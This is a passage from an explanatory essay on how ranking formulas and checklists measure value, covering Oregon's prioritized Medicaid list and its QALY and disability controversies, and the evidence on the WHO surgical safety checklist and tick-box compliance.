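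Welfare Quality's designers followed much of Alexandrova's advice. They consulted citizens about the criteria before settling the list, and citizen juries in Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom later discussed the scoring. But the designers made their judgments public mostly after making them, and the experts who shaped the curves never debated the values directly. Instead, the experts scored imaginary farms, and analysts derived a formula from the scores. People can often judge a case more easily than they can state a weight, but this method also meant that nobody had to defend the weights.

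However, at least one fault in the scheme came from its arithmetic rather than from mixing fact and value. The scheme could count a missing water bowl as worse than a dead cow, which no one involved believed and no theory of welfare implies. Consulting people about values would not have revealed this. The team needed to change one input at a time and see how the result changed, as later researchers did.

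The Belgian survey suggests that when people disagree about values, consulting them may not produce a single set of weights. The scheme partly allows for this by keeping the results for every measure, criterion and principle alongside the overall category. A dairy company that cares most about lameness can set its own limit for it, but a shopper can do the same only if the seller publishes more than the label.

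## Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments

In 1989 the Oregon legislature decided to offer Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans, to every legal resident below the federal poverty line. About 16 per cent of Oregonians had no insurance. Most people could get Medicaid only if they belonged to a category such as families with dependent children, and even those families generally had to earn less than half the poverty line. To pay for the new members, the state planned to cover fewer treatments. A Health Services Commission would rank all health services, the legislature would set a budget, and Medicaid would pay for services in ranked order until the budget ran out.

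The law required a list of services ranked "from the most important to the least important" according to their comparative benefits to the whole population served. Nearly the same wording is still in Oregon's statutes, in *ORS 414.690*. The law did not define what makes a service important. The legislature could decide how far down the list the state would pay for treatments, but it could not change their order. In a bad year, it was supposed to cut treatments from the bottom of the list instead of dropping people or paying doctors less. DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan, explain in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that lawmakers wanted to stop rationing care by excluding people from insurance.

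### What the commission asked the public

The commission had eleven volunteer members: five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers of health care. It held 12 public hearings, and a non-profit organisation ran 47 community meetings on its behalf. About 1,000 people attended the community meetings. Most of them worked in health care, and the poor and uninsured were under-represented.

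The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) lists 13 values that came out of the meetings, including prevention, quality of life, equity, personal choice and community compassion. Nobody at the meetings ranked these values or put numbers on them. The numbers came from a telephone survey of 1,001 residents, for which the commission adapted the Quality of Well-Being scale.

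Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed this scale in California. It turns a description of someone's health into a number between 0 (death) and 1 (full health). In 1974 and 1975, 866 residents of the San Diego area rated written cases that combined symptoms with limits on mobility, physical activity and social activity. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each problem lowers the score.

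The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, gives an example in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992). A person loses 0.257 for a cough, wheezing or shortness of breath, 0.077 for spending most of the day in bed or in a chair, and 0.061 for being able to look after herself but not do her job or other main activity. She loses nothing for mobility, which is normal.

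1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605

Multiplying such a score by time gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years in this state count as 6.05 QALYs, about the same as six years in full health.

Oregon's interviewers asked people to imagine each of 6 limitations and 23 symptoms as permanent and rate it from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). More than half of the results were within 20 per cent of the Californian ones. A few were very different, and some made little sense when compared with each other.

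| Problem | Taken from full health, Oregon | Taken from full health, California |
|---|---|---|
| In bed, or in a wheelchair someone else controls | 0.560 | 0.077 |
| Walker, or wheelchair under one's own control | 0.373 | 0.060 |
| Overweight, or acne on the face | 0.215 | 0.186 |
| Losses of consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | 0.114 | 0.407 |
| Glasses or contact lenses | 0.055 | 0.101 |
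| Having to stay in a hospital or nursing home | 0.049 | 0.090 |

On Oregon's figures, acne was nearly twice as bad as losing consciousness, and wearing glasses was slightly worse than having to live in a nursing home. One possible explanation, from the Office of Technology Assessment, is the order of the interview questions. Interviewers first described someone with four problems: staying in hospital, being confined to bed or a wheelchair, needing help to eat or use the toilet, and losing consciousness. They then removed one problem at a time, and the analysts took the change in the rating as the weight of the problem removed. Interviewers removed losing consciousness first. A respondent who rated the other three problems together as close to death had few points left to take off for it. The wheelchair was the last problem left, so its weight was the full difference between its rating and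 full health.

About 38 per cent of respondents also gave some answers that contradicted each other. Eight people rated the best possible health below the worst. At this stage the commission changed one weight by hand, setting the loss from taking prescribed medicine to zero instead of the survey's 0.123, because it did not think taking medicine was a serious problem.

### Dividing cost by benefit

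The commission ranked condition-treatment pairs, such as appendicitis with removal of the appendix. There were few good studies of outcomes, so it asked clinicians to estimate what would have happened to an average patient after five years with and without treatment. The survey weights turned these outcomes into a single figure for each case, and the difference between the two figures was the net benefit, NB. With C for the cost of treatment and D for the number of years the benefit lasts, the first formula was:

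C / (NB × D)

The result is the cost of one QALY, and treatments with a lower cost ranked higher on the list. The Office of Technology Assessment worked through the example of operations for chronic middle-ear infection in its 1992 evaluation. A copy of the evaluation accompanies Terdal's (2024) testimony, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

| Outcome after five years | Value | Without treatment | With treatment |
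|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Trouble learning or remembering, and limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Full health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Average value | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The net benefit is 0.241. The operations cost $1,500 and the benefit lasts for the 69 years the child can expect to live, so one QALY costs 1,500 / (0.241 × 69), or about $90. This result depends heavily on the clinicians' estimate that 15 per cent of untreated children would die. If they had said 1 per cent and counted the other 14 per cent among the children who recover, the net benefit would have been 0.101 and the cost per QALY about $215.

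The formula also left out most of the values people had expressed at the meetings. According to the commission, net benefit directly reflects only three of the 13: quality of life, ability to function and effectiveness of treatment. The divisor and the price added length of life and cost-effectiveness. There was no criterion for equity or community compassion.

### Tooth caps beside appendicitis

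The commission had a first list in May 1990. It ranked dental caps for teeth with exposed pulp about as high as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the mother, according to *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001). DiPrete and Coffman recall that correcting teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for very serious conditions. The list conflicted with the judgment of every commissioner, doctor or not, and the commission never sent it to the legislature.

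This can happen even when all the figures are right, because the formula divides cost by benefit. Baron and Ubel imagine a treatment that costs $100 and yields 0.01 QALYs, and another that costs $10,000 and yields one QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so they tie. The state can give the first treatment to 100 patients for the price of giving the second to one, and the formula treats these as equally good ways to spend the money. As with the piglets' tails, many small benefits can add up to match one large one.

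Hadorn notes in *Oregon priority setting process* that the standard theory of cost-effectiveness analysis recommends dividing each service's cost by its expected benefit because this produces the greatest total benefit for a given budget. A high place on such a list means that a treatment provides a lot of benefit for its cost, whether or not the condition is grave. But the legislature had asked for the most important services first, and the commissioners read the list that way. DiPrete and Coffman say the commission learned that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

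### Three explanations of the failure

Some experts blamed the data, and the survey weights for wheelchairs and loss of consciousness support them, as does the ear example. Evidence also suggests that people exaggerate minor complaints when they rate them on a scale, an error that would move treatments such as tooth caps up the list. Baron and Ubel describe an earlier study in which Ubel and colleagues asked people about a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurts about once a month and responds to aspirin. The average rating was 92 out of 100, which makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death. If the rating is taken literally, curing 13 such cysts would do more good than saving a life for the same number of years. Oregon's weight for glasses similarly implies that about 18 pairs do as much good as saving a life.

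David Hadorn, a doctor whose own classification of treatments the commission had considered, argued in 1991 that better data would not have saved the list. In his view, people believe they have a duty to help someone whose life is in danger, even if the same money could do more good elsewhere. This is called the rule of rescue. Cost-effectiveness does not account for this duty, he argued, so a list based on cost-effectiveness will always look wrong to them. Some ethicists reply that the rule should not guide public spending, because it favours the patient everyone can see over others who will die unnoticed.

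Other researchers think a formula could include rescue if the survey instead asked people to choose between saving lives and curing a condition. Suppose someone rates a condition at 0.5, halfway between death and full health. The same person might prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of that condition. Each cure is then worth at most a quarter of a life, so the value of living with the condition is at least 0.75. Using this choice instead of the rating would move treatments for non-fatal conditions down the list and leave life-saving ones where they were.

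The physician David Eddy raised the possibility that the results were broadly sound and people simply disliked them. Baron and Ubel tested a similar idea. They had 70 people rate 16 treatments, knowing what each cost, and then showed them a priority list built from their own ratings. Two thirds wanted to change it. They tended to move up expensive treatments and those they had rated most beneficial when cost was not mentioned. Baron and Ubel think people consider both cost and benefit when they have to give a number, but mostly benefit when they look over a ranking.

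The effects were small, with average correlations of about 0.1, and the participants were volunteers recruited through web pages. In another experiment, participants wanted fewer changes when the researchers first asked them whether each treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death. That result supports the critics of the data, because the researchers designed the question to correct exaggerated ratings of minor conditions.

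This evidence doesn't settle whether Oregon's commissioners were right to reject their list. People who revise a ranking may have forgotten about cost, or they may have noticed something they had missed when rating treatments one at a time. The explanations could all be partly true. Oregon's data were poor, but even with correct data the formula would have treated 100 small benefits as equal to one large one, and nobody had asked the public whether it should.

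### Categories first, then moves by hand

The commission kept the survey but gave it a smaller role. It sorted the treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories first. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person who needs the service, and how essential it was to basic care. Infertility treatment, for instance, might get 10 for value to the individual, 2 for value to society and 1 for being essential to basic care. The commissioners weighted and compared the scores, argued about them, and scored again.

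Treatments that prevent death and restore full health in acute conditions ranked first, followed by maternity care. Children's preventive care ranked fourth and comfort care for the dying seventh. Treatments that make little or no difference to quality of life ranked last. Comfort care would have ranked low under the original formula, which rewards years of life, so using categories gave compassion weight that it didn't have under the formula.

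The categories also needed operational criteria. A condition counted as fatal if at least 1 per cent of untreated patients would die of it. Chronic ear infection would count as fatal by that test, according to the clinicians' figures.

Within each category, the commission first ranked treatments by net benefit, without considering cost. It then moved individual lines by hand where their rank seemed unreasonable, taking into account factors such as public health, cost and how common the condition was. It also ranked preventing a disease above treating it once it had become severe. Its final list, in 1991, had 709 lines.

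Little of the original calculation survived. The Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) reports that the final order rested on the commissioners' judgments because the data on outcomes were inadequate. Tengs and colleagues (1996) compared later versions of the list with estimates of cost-effectiveness and found only a weak relation. That is a failure if the list was meant to get the most health from the budget, but much less of one if it was meant to put the most important services first. In the second case, however, the main evidence that the list succeeded was the commissioners' own judgment.

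### The disability objection

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way. On 3 August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services refused, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had just come into effect. In its legal analysis, also among the papers Terdal submitted, the department said the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a nondisabled person's.

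One complaint was that, because of who had answered it, the survey measured prejudice and passed that prejudice on to the ranking. People without a disability tend to rate life with it as worse than people who have it do. The commission had noticed this in its own results, where people who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than those who had not.

The other complaint would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights. Suppose two life-saving treatments cost the same and add the same number of years, but one restores full health while the other leaves patients using a wheelchair. With Oregon's weight of 0.373, the second has a net benefit of 0.627 instead of 1, so each QALY appears to cost about 60 per cent more. Patients who want to go on living may see no reason why their lives should rank lower. The department objected to "quality of life" and "ability to function" for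 this reason, although both had come from the community meetings. With the Californian weight of 0.060, the increase would be only about 6 per cent, so the order in which interviewers asked their questions may have accidentally made the problem worse.

Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey's influence was real but limited. The department pointed out that, according to the state's own analysis, replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one of them 161 places. It also objected to individual lines. Liver transplants were at line 366 for most patients with cirrhosis but at line 690, below the proposed cut-off, for those whose cirrhosis was caused by alcohol. The department found no medical reason for the difference and regarded alcoholism as a disability.

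DiPrete and Coffman write that the commissioners did not think their method was biased but reluctantly removed the survey data. The federal government would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. That left little to calculate, so the commissioners relied more on their own judgment, using it to restore values people had expressed at the meetings. The change removed a biased measurement but also made it harder for outsiders to see how much disability counted in the ranking.

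The Clinton administration approved the plan in 1993, according to *The Oregon Health Plan*, a blog post by Kitzhaber, the politician who led the reform and later became governor. The list took effect in February 1994.

### The formula of 2008

Twelve years later the commission replaced the method. It had come to think that Medicaid should do more to keep people well, and it found support for this in earlier public meetings and surveys. The new list took effect in January 2008 and has nine categories, each with a weight.

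| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Maternity and newborn care | 100 |
| Prevention and screening | 95 |
| Management of chronic disease | 75 |
| Reproductive services | 70 |
| Comfort care | 65 |
| Fatal conditions, treatment to cure or modify the disease | 40 |
| Nonfatal conditions, treatment to cure or modify the disease | 20 |
| Conditions that get better by themselves | 5 |
| Care that makes little or no difference | 1 |

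The formula adds up ratings for the effect on healthy life, suffering, effects on other people and the vulnerability of those affected. For the two "cure or modify" categories, it also adds a rating for preventing complications. It then multiplies the sum by the category weight, the treatment's effectiveness and the share of cases that need it. Cost is used only to break ties. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) gives two examples.

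| | Schizophrenia | Minor sprains |
|---|---|---|
| Category weight | 75 | 5 |
| Healthy life (0–10) | 8 | 1 |
| Suffering (0–5) | 4 | 1 |
| Effects on other people (0–5) | 4 | 0 |
| Vulnerability (0–5) | 0 | 0 |
| Effectiveness (0–5) | 3 | 2 |
| Need for service (0–1) | 1 | 0.1 |

Schizophrenia: 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600

Minor sprains: 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2

A condition's score depends heavily on its category. Schizophrenia counts as a chronic disease to manage, while a single episode of major depression is in the category for fatal conditions, which has a weight of 40. In that category, schizophrenia would score 1,920 with the same ratings, or 2,520 with full marks for preventing complications. The ratings are also open to argument. The state defines vulnerable groups as including people with certain debilitating illnesses, yet it gives schizophrenia a zero for vulnerability.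 A rating of 5 would have raised its score to 4,725.

The new weights partly reversed the earlier repair. In 1991 life-saving treatment for acute conditions came first, but fatal conditions now have a lower weight than contraception. The Independence Institute complained in an opinion piece that the list was drifting away from saving lives in immediate danger towards politically popular care. A treatment's score also depends on its effectiveness, which multiplies everything else. A hypothetical operation in the category for fatal conditions, rated 10 for healthy life, 3 for suffering, 5 for preventing complications and 5 for effectiveness, would score 40 × 18 × 5 = 3,600, the same as schizophrenia. But a moderately effective treatment for a deadly disease can now rank well below routine care.

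### Why the commissioners moved fewer lines

The commissioners still moved lines by hand when the formula put them in the wrong place. The Oregon Health Authority says they moved over 70 per cent of lines under the previous method and fewer than 5 per cent under the new one, which is fewer than 34 of the 680 lines on the new list.

The drop in corrections is only weak evidence that the new formula captures what the commissioners care about, because the old formula was very crude. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* (2006) puts the earlier figure at about 75 per cent and explains that it refers to the 1994 list. The computer had sorted that list only by prevention of death and cost, the two factors the federal government allowed. Almost any formula that also considered suffering or effectiveness would have needed fewer corrections.

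The review also describes how the commission chose the weights. Members already knew that some services in a lower category should rank above some in a higher one. A workgroup looked for a way to mix the categories and found that multiplying by a weight gave an appropriate result in most cases. So members judged the weights by whether they produced an order they agreed with. The medical director and volunteer doctors supplied the ratings, and commission doctors checked them for consistency. The nine weights and up to seven ratings for each line left plenty of room to adjust the formula to produce the order members wanted.

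Fitting a formula to considered judgments, as Welfare Quality's analysts did, is legitimate. It has an advantage over moving hundreds of lines by hand because anyone can see the weights, such as 75 for chronic disease and 40 for fatal disease, and object to them, whereas the reasons for a move by hand may never be made public. But if the commissioners chose the weights to match their own answers, their later agreement with the results is weak evidence that the weights are right.

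A better test would use treatments that played no part in choosing the weights. One group of doctors would rate the treatments without seeing where their ratings placed each one, and another group, ideally including patients, would rank them without seeing the formula. If the two orders agreed, the formula would reflect something more general than the commissioners' reactions to one list. The commission's published accounts describe no such test. The commission also had little evidence of outside support. It sent a survey on the new emphasis to over 200 doctors and organisations, but only 31 replied, of which 30 approved.

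The two published examples could not have shown a failure that affected patients, because neither condition crossed the cutoff for coverage. Schizophrenia rose from line 159 to line 27, but Medicaid had covered everything down to line 530, so it paid for the treatment either way. Minor sprains went from line 626 to 628 and stayed uncovered. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the set of uncovered services would hardly change if funding stayed the same. A formula can rearrange hundreds of lines without affecting anyone's care, and agreement among commissioners matters most for the few treatments close to the cutoff.

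### The line and its future

The coverage line proved hard to move. DiPrete and Coffman report that the federal government was reluctant to let Oregon cut services when revenue fell, and that serious but treatable conditions began just above line 530. Covered treatments accounted for about 90 per cent of what the whole list would have cost, partly because much expensive care ranked high and Medicaid always paid for diagnosis. So the state went back to reducing the number of people covered. Enrolment in the part of the plan for adults outside the traditional categories fell from over 100,000 to under 24,000 in about three years. A working group considered dropping more than 200 further lines to cover more people, but found that this would pay for only about 4,000 and advised against it.

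The Health Evidence Review Commission took over the list in 2012. By March 2026 it had 660 lines, and the first 469 were covered, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*.

The disability objection returned in 2024 with Senate Bill 1508, which proposed to ban the use of QALYs in ranking services. Paul Terdal, a volunteer health advocate who had researched the subject for the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, supported the bill by sending legislators the 1992 refusal letter. The published 2008 formula contains no QALYs, but it may have a similar problem in its rating for healthy life, which the state defines as the size of the benefit compared with no treatment. A doctor who thinks disability makes life much worse may give a lower number to a treatment that leaves patients disabled. Removing QALYs would not by itself prevent this, because the doctor's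 judgment would be part of a score between 0 and 10.

Oregon's federal permission to limit Medicaid benefits by the list is due to end on 1 January 2027. Without it, the state cannot refuse to pay for a treatment just because it falls below the line.

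## The surgical safety checklist

In June 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a checklist for operating theatres. Surgeons were carrying out an estimated 234 million operations a year, and earlier studies suggested that at least half of surgical complications were avoidable. The checklist has 19 items but no weights or total score, unlike Oregon's list or the Welfare Quality scheme. A team should complete every item for every patient, so labelling a specimen correctly cannot make up for forgetting an antibiotic.

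*Checking In On The Checklist*, a report by the safer-surgery charity Lifebox, describes the aims behind the WHO's surgical safety checklist. The WHO wanted to prevent mistakes that should never happen, such as operating on the wrong side of the body, and to make anaesthesia safer, reduce infections and improve teamwork. To use the checklist, the surgical team stops three times and goes through the items aloud.

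| Pause | Facts to check | Things to talk about |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | Patient has confirmed identity, site, operation and consent; site marked; anaesthesia machine and drugs checked; oxygen monitor working; allergies; airway risks; readiness for heavy bleeding | – |
| Time out, before the first cut | Patient, site and operation; antibiotics given within the past hour; scans on display | Everyone's name and role; the surgeon's concerns; the anaesthetist's concerns; the nurses' concerns |
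| Sign out, before the patient leaves | Operation recorded; needles, sponges and instruments counted; specimen labelled | Problems with equipment; concerns about recovery |

Thirteen of the checklist's nineteen items are facts for the team to check. The other six are prompts for team members to talk to each other, and the designers hoped these conversations would change how teams behave.

### Why some items are easier to tick than to verify

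Giving an antibiotic leaves traces, such as a time in the drug record and an empty vial, so anyone who doubts the tick can check them. The reason for the item is also well understood. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) cites studies in which well-timed antibiotics cut wound infections by 33 to 88 per cent.

The introductions work less directly, if they work at all. People in an operating theatre may never have met, and the hope is that a nurse who has already said her name aloud will find it easier to speak up when she sees the surgeon about to remove the wrong kidney. No item on the list states that anyone may speak up. The introductions are a weak proxy for willingness to do so, because a team can mumble their names in five seconds while the surgeon looks at a scan, and the form will have the same tick as if everyone had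 stopped and listened. An observer could verify the difference only by waiting for a mistake and seeing whether the nurse objected, and most operations have no such moment.

*Improving Compliance With the Surgical Safety Checklist* describes an audit at a hospital in Sudan. In July 2025 the auditors read 50 operation notes and found team introductions recorded in 11. The hospital then trained its staff, put up reminders and adopted a standard template for the notes. Introductions were recorded in all of the next 50 notes. Staff may well have begun to introduce themselves, but a template with a line for introductions could produce the same result even if they had not.

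### Three studies that disagree

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. Data collectors followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, each until discharge or for 30 days.

From 2010, Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared about 216,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist.

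*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start the treatment in random order until all of them have it. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals switched to the checklist three to four weeks apart. For part of the study some specialties used it and others did not, so the researchers could partly separate its effect from any general trend in outcomes.

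| Study | Complications, without and with checklist | Deaths, without and with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | 11.0% and 7.0% | 1.5% and 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 3.86% and 3.82% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2 hospitals | 19.9% and 11.5% | 1.6% and 1.0% |

Both falls in the eight-hospital study were statistically significant. In Norway only the fall in complications was, and in Ontario neither was.

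The study had no control group, so the eight hospitals might have been improving anyway. Haynes and colleagues kept it under a year to make this less likely. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is watching. Results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the operating theatre, although staff knew about the study either way.

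Results at two of the eight hospitals suggest different explanations for the improvement. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The fall in infections is enough to account for the hospital's whole improvement, and it came from a checklist item that checks a fact. At another, in a rich country, staff already took all six tracked safety steps for 94 per cent of patients, and the checklist did not change this figure. Complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Perhaps the conversations helped, since the hospital had held no formal team briefings before. But Haynes and colleagues could not measure how well teams carried out the introductions, briefings and debriefings, so there are no data to test this explanation.

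The Norwegian figure of 11.5 per cent covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist, and leaves out 820 in which it used only some of them or none. Teams may skip a checklist when they are in a hurry, which is also when patients are at greater risk. At a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, staff had not filled in the form for 38 per cent of emergency operations, according to a 2026 audit, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*. Leaving out such operations could make the checklist look better than it is.

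In Norway the difference was small. When Haugen and colleagues counted all 3,083 operations, including those without the full checklist, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. These figures imply a rate of about 15 per cent for the 820 operations without the full checklist, still well below the baseline of 19.9. Most of those teams had used part of the list, which may have helped, but some of the improvement may have had other causes. The share of orthopaedic operations also rose from 33 to 55 per cent between the two stages. After adjusting for this, trends over time and other differences, the researchers still found that the odds of a complication were 1.84 times as high without the checklist. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because there were only five specialties to put in random order.

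### Why the results may differ

The Ontario study also had no control group, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain the disagreement. If surgery was getting safer everywhere, the checklist would have looked more effective than it was in both studies.

The findings on deaths conflict less than they appear to. Ontario's death rate was already low, so the checklist had less room to reduce it. In the four rich-country hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The Ontario confidence interval is compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a halving.

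The findings on complications are harder to reconcile. Complications fell from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent in the rich-country hospitals but hardly changed in Ontario. The difference may be partly due to how the researchers counted them. Haynes and colleagues had trained data collectors at each hospital, while the Ontario study relied on administrative records, which can miss complications and so miss a fall in them. The Norwegian study used routine codes too, but it included minor problems such as urinary infections and checked the codes against patients' medical records.

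The hospitals also adopted the checklist in different ways. Each of the eight had a local investigator leading the work, the support of its managers and a full-time data collector. Before introducing the checklist, the investigators learned where their own hospitals were weak. Ontario's hospitals adopted it under a government requirement and reported using it in nearly every operation. If many of them adopted it mainly on paper, that would explain the result. But the Ontario researchers did not watch any operations, so their data cannot confirm this.

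Recent reviews don't settle the matter. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a narrative review from July 2026, associates checklists with fewer complications and deaths across many kinds of surgery, but it does not pool the results of different studies or explain why Ontario saw so little change.

### Recorded use and observed use

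Several researchers have compared checklist forms with what teams do. Salgado, Barber and Danic scored audio recordings from operating theatres. Teams carried out the checklist accurately 73.6 per cent of the time, whereas earlier reports gave a figure of 97.6 per cent. They did worst at the last pause, when the operation is over and people want to leave.

*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found that staff at a children's hospital often left out individual items, and attributed this to the way the hospital had introduced the list. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, including Levy, 2014) describes a hospital where the overall rate of checklist use looked acceptable. When trained observers then watched 144 operations, the typical team covered four of the 14 points required before the first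 cut, and no team completed all of them.

Most staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently. Several said that colleagues marked it as complete when it wasn't.

These are cases of empty compliance, which takes two forms in surgery. Someone may tick an item that nobody carried out, as the interviewees described, or the team may say all the right words while nobody pays attention. An observer with a copy of the list can catch a false tick fairly easily, but has to judge whether people are paying attention, and a recording may not show inattention at all.

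Tick counts encourage both, because ticking a box takes less time than stopping a whole team and improves the hospital's figures just as much. *Safety Checklists Hold Potential But Healthcare Industry Needs to Reexamine Fundamentals* (2016), from the Physician-Patient Alliance for Health & Safety, quotes a viewpoint in a BMJ journal which warns that high compliance does not guarantee that the team did the task well. Managers in Nepal could at least see from the blank forms where the checklist was failing, but the audit would have found no problem if staff had ticked every box afterwards.

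### What a checklist leaves out

In the Keystone project, 103 intensive care units in Michigan reduced bloodstream infections from catheters by up to 66 per cent over 18 months. Newspapers credited the simple checklist that the units used. Two of the project's investigators, Peter Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, rejected this explanation in the best-known argument about the limits of checklists, which they made with the sociologists Charles Bosk and Mary Dixon-Woods.

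In *Reality check for checklists* (2009), Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe Keystone as a large effort to change how hospitals worked. It recruited supporters on the wards, obtained resources from hospital managers, shifted power between professions and gave people social reasons to cooperate. Units also shared experience with each other and received figures on their own infections. A hospital that copied only the checklist would get none of this.

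Their essay, quoted in Running Hospital's *Checklists ain't all* (2010), says that safer care needs someone to summarise and simplify what staff should do, measure outcomes and report them back, and improve the culture. A checklist helps with the first of these. Interviewed by Nichols in *Reality Check for Checklists*, Bosk says that anything that gets people talking about their work is probably good for safety, while anything that makes the work mechanical is bad. He thinks checklists "could go either way".

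Bosk and colleagues think surgeons, who are often compared with pilots, are more like baggage handlers. Like pilots, who use checklists for take-off and landing, baggage handlers have checklists. But the bags come in all shapes, change planes and are often in poor condition, and some still end up in the wrong city.

Every unit in Keystone received the whole package, so its results cannot show how much the checklist would have achieved alone. The essay's estimate, "on its own, not much", is an informed opinion, since Pronovost and Goeschel knew what the project had involved beyond the list.

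This view also makes checklists harder to test. In his foreword to Lifebox's full report, Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led their development, writes that the checklist works only in teams committed to teamwork, discipline and humility. He may be right, but if people blame poor commitment whenever a checklist fails, no result can count against it. Anyone testing a checklist needs to measure how well a hospital has introduced it before they know what happened to the patients.

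### Practices that seem to keep the purpose alive

Rogers and colleagues tried to repair the checklist at their hospital over two years. They held safety workshops, let staff adapt the list and introduced report cards. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, adds that the hospital clarified what each item meant and what people were expected to do. The hospital had assumed that surgeons would lead the checklist but had never specified their role.

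| | Before | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations observed | 144 | 373 | 356 |
| Points completed, of all points observed | 30% | 78% | 96% |
| Operations with every point completed | 0% | 19% | 61% |

The last two rows describe the same operations, and a hospital could publish either as its compliance rate. A team that completes each of the 14 items 96 per cent of the time will complete all of them only about 56 per cent of the time if lapses are independent (0.96^14). The rate for completing all 14 matters more if every item is essential.

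The improvement is too large to be chance, but there was no comparison hospital, and the staff made several changes at once. The researchers also measured whether teams completed the points. This is closer to the aim than counting ticks, but it doesn't show that patients came to less harm. The evidence for each practice is therefore weaker than it may appear from the table.

All three successful programmes described here adapted the checklist. The eight hospitals translated it where necessary and fitted it to their routines, the Norwegians used a 20-item version, and staff at the children's hospital helped rewrite theirs. None of these studies compared an adapted list with the original. Adaptation could also do harm if staff use it to remove items they find awkward, such as introductions.

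Naming someone to lead the pauses may help, because a team is likely to skip a pause if everyone expects someone else to call it, as may have happened at the children's hospital. But the evidence comes from one hospital, where naming a leader was one of several changes.

**Training in the reasons.** Someone who knows that introductions are meant to help people speak up has a reason to wait until the surgeon is listening. The Norwegian hospitals gave standard lectures to every specialty as part of a programme that did well in a randomised trial. That is the strongest support any of these practices has, but the trial compared the whole programme with usual care, so it cannot separate the effect of the lectures from the rest.

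**Observation instead of tick counts.** Good evidence from several hospitals shows that observers find failures that don't show on the forms. Whether finding them makes patients safer is much less certain. For *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (2018), Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues had independent observers in Graz follow all three pauses on unannounced-style "snapshot" visits, rate them on a four-point scale and report possible improvements. Colorado hospitals had reported that checklists were standard practice, but a survey suggested otherwise. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues therefore collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals.

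Teams will also probably do better than usual when they know they are being watched, so the observed figures may still be too high. If a hospital rewards teams for saying all the items aloud, they may learn to recite them by rote.

Another approach is to involve someone with a stake in the answers. *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged* describes observations of 484 checklists before children's anaesthesia. Of six points that parents would know about, such as the child's allergies and weight, teams typically covered five with a parent in the room and two without. Parents may have been absent from the more difficult cases, so their presence may not explain the whole difference. Still, a parent can notice a wrong name or a missed allergy.

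### Do checklists replace expertise?

According to Nichols, many doctors believe checklists undermine their expertise and slow down urgent decisions. An experienced anaesthetist may see little point in someone asking whether she has checked the patient's airway.

Defenders reply that a list frees attention for work that needs expertise. If the list reminds the team to give the antibiotic, the anaesthetist can think about the patient's weak heart. Pronovost, quoted in Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*, thinks checklists help people remember, prompt them to take every step and make minimum expectations clear. The WHO's items also allow for judgment. A team can record that antibiotics are not indicated or that site marking does not apply, and the surgeon's review of critical steps has no prescribed answer.

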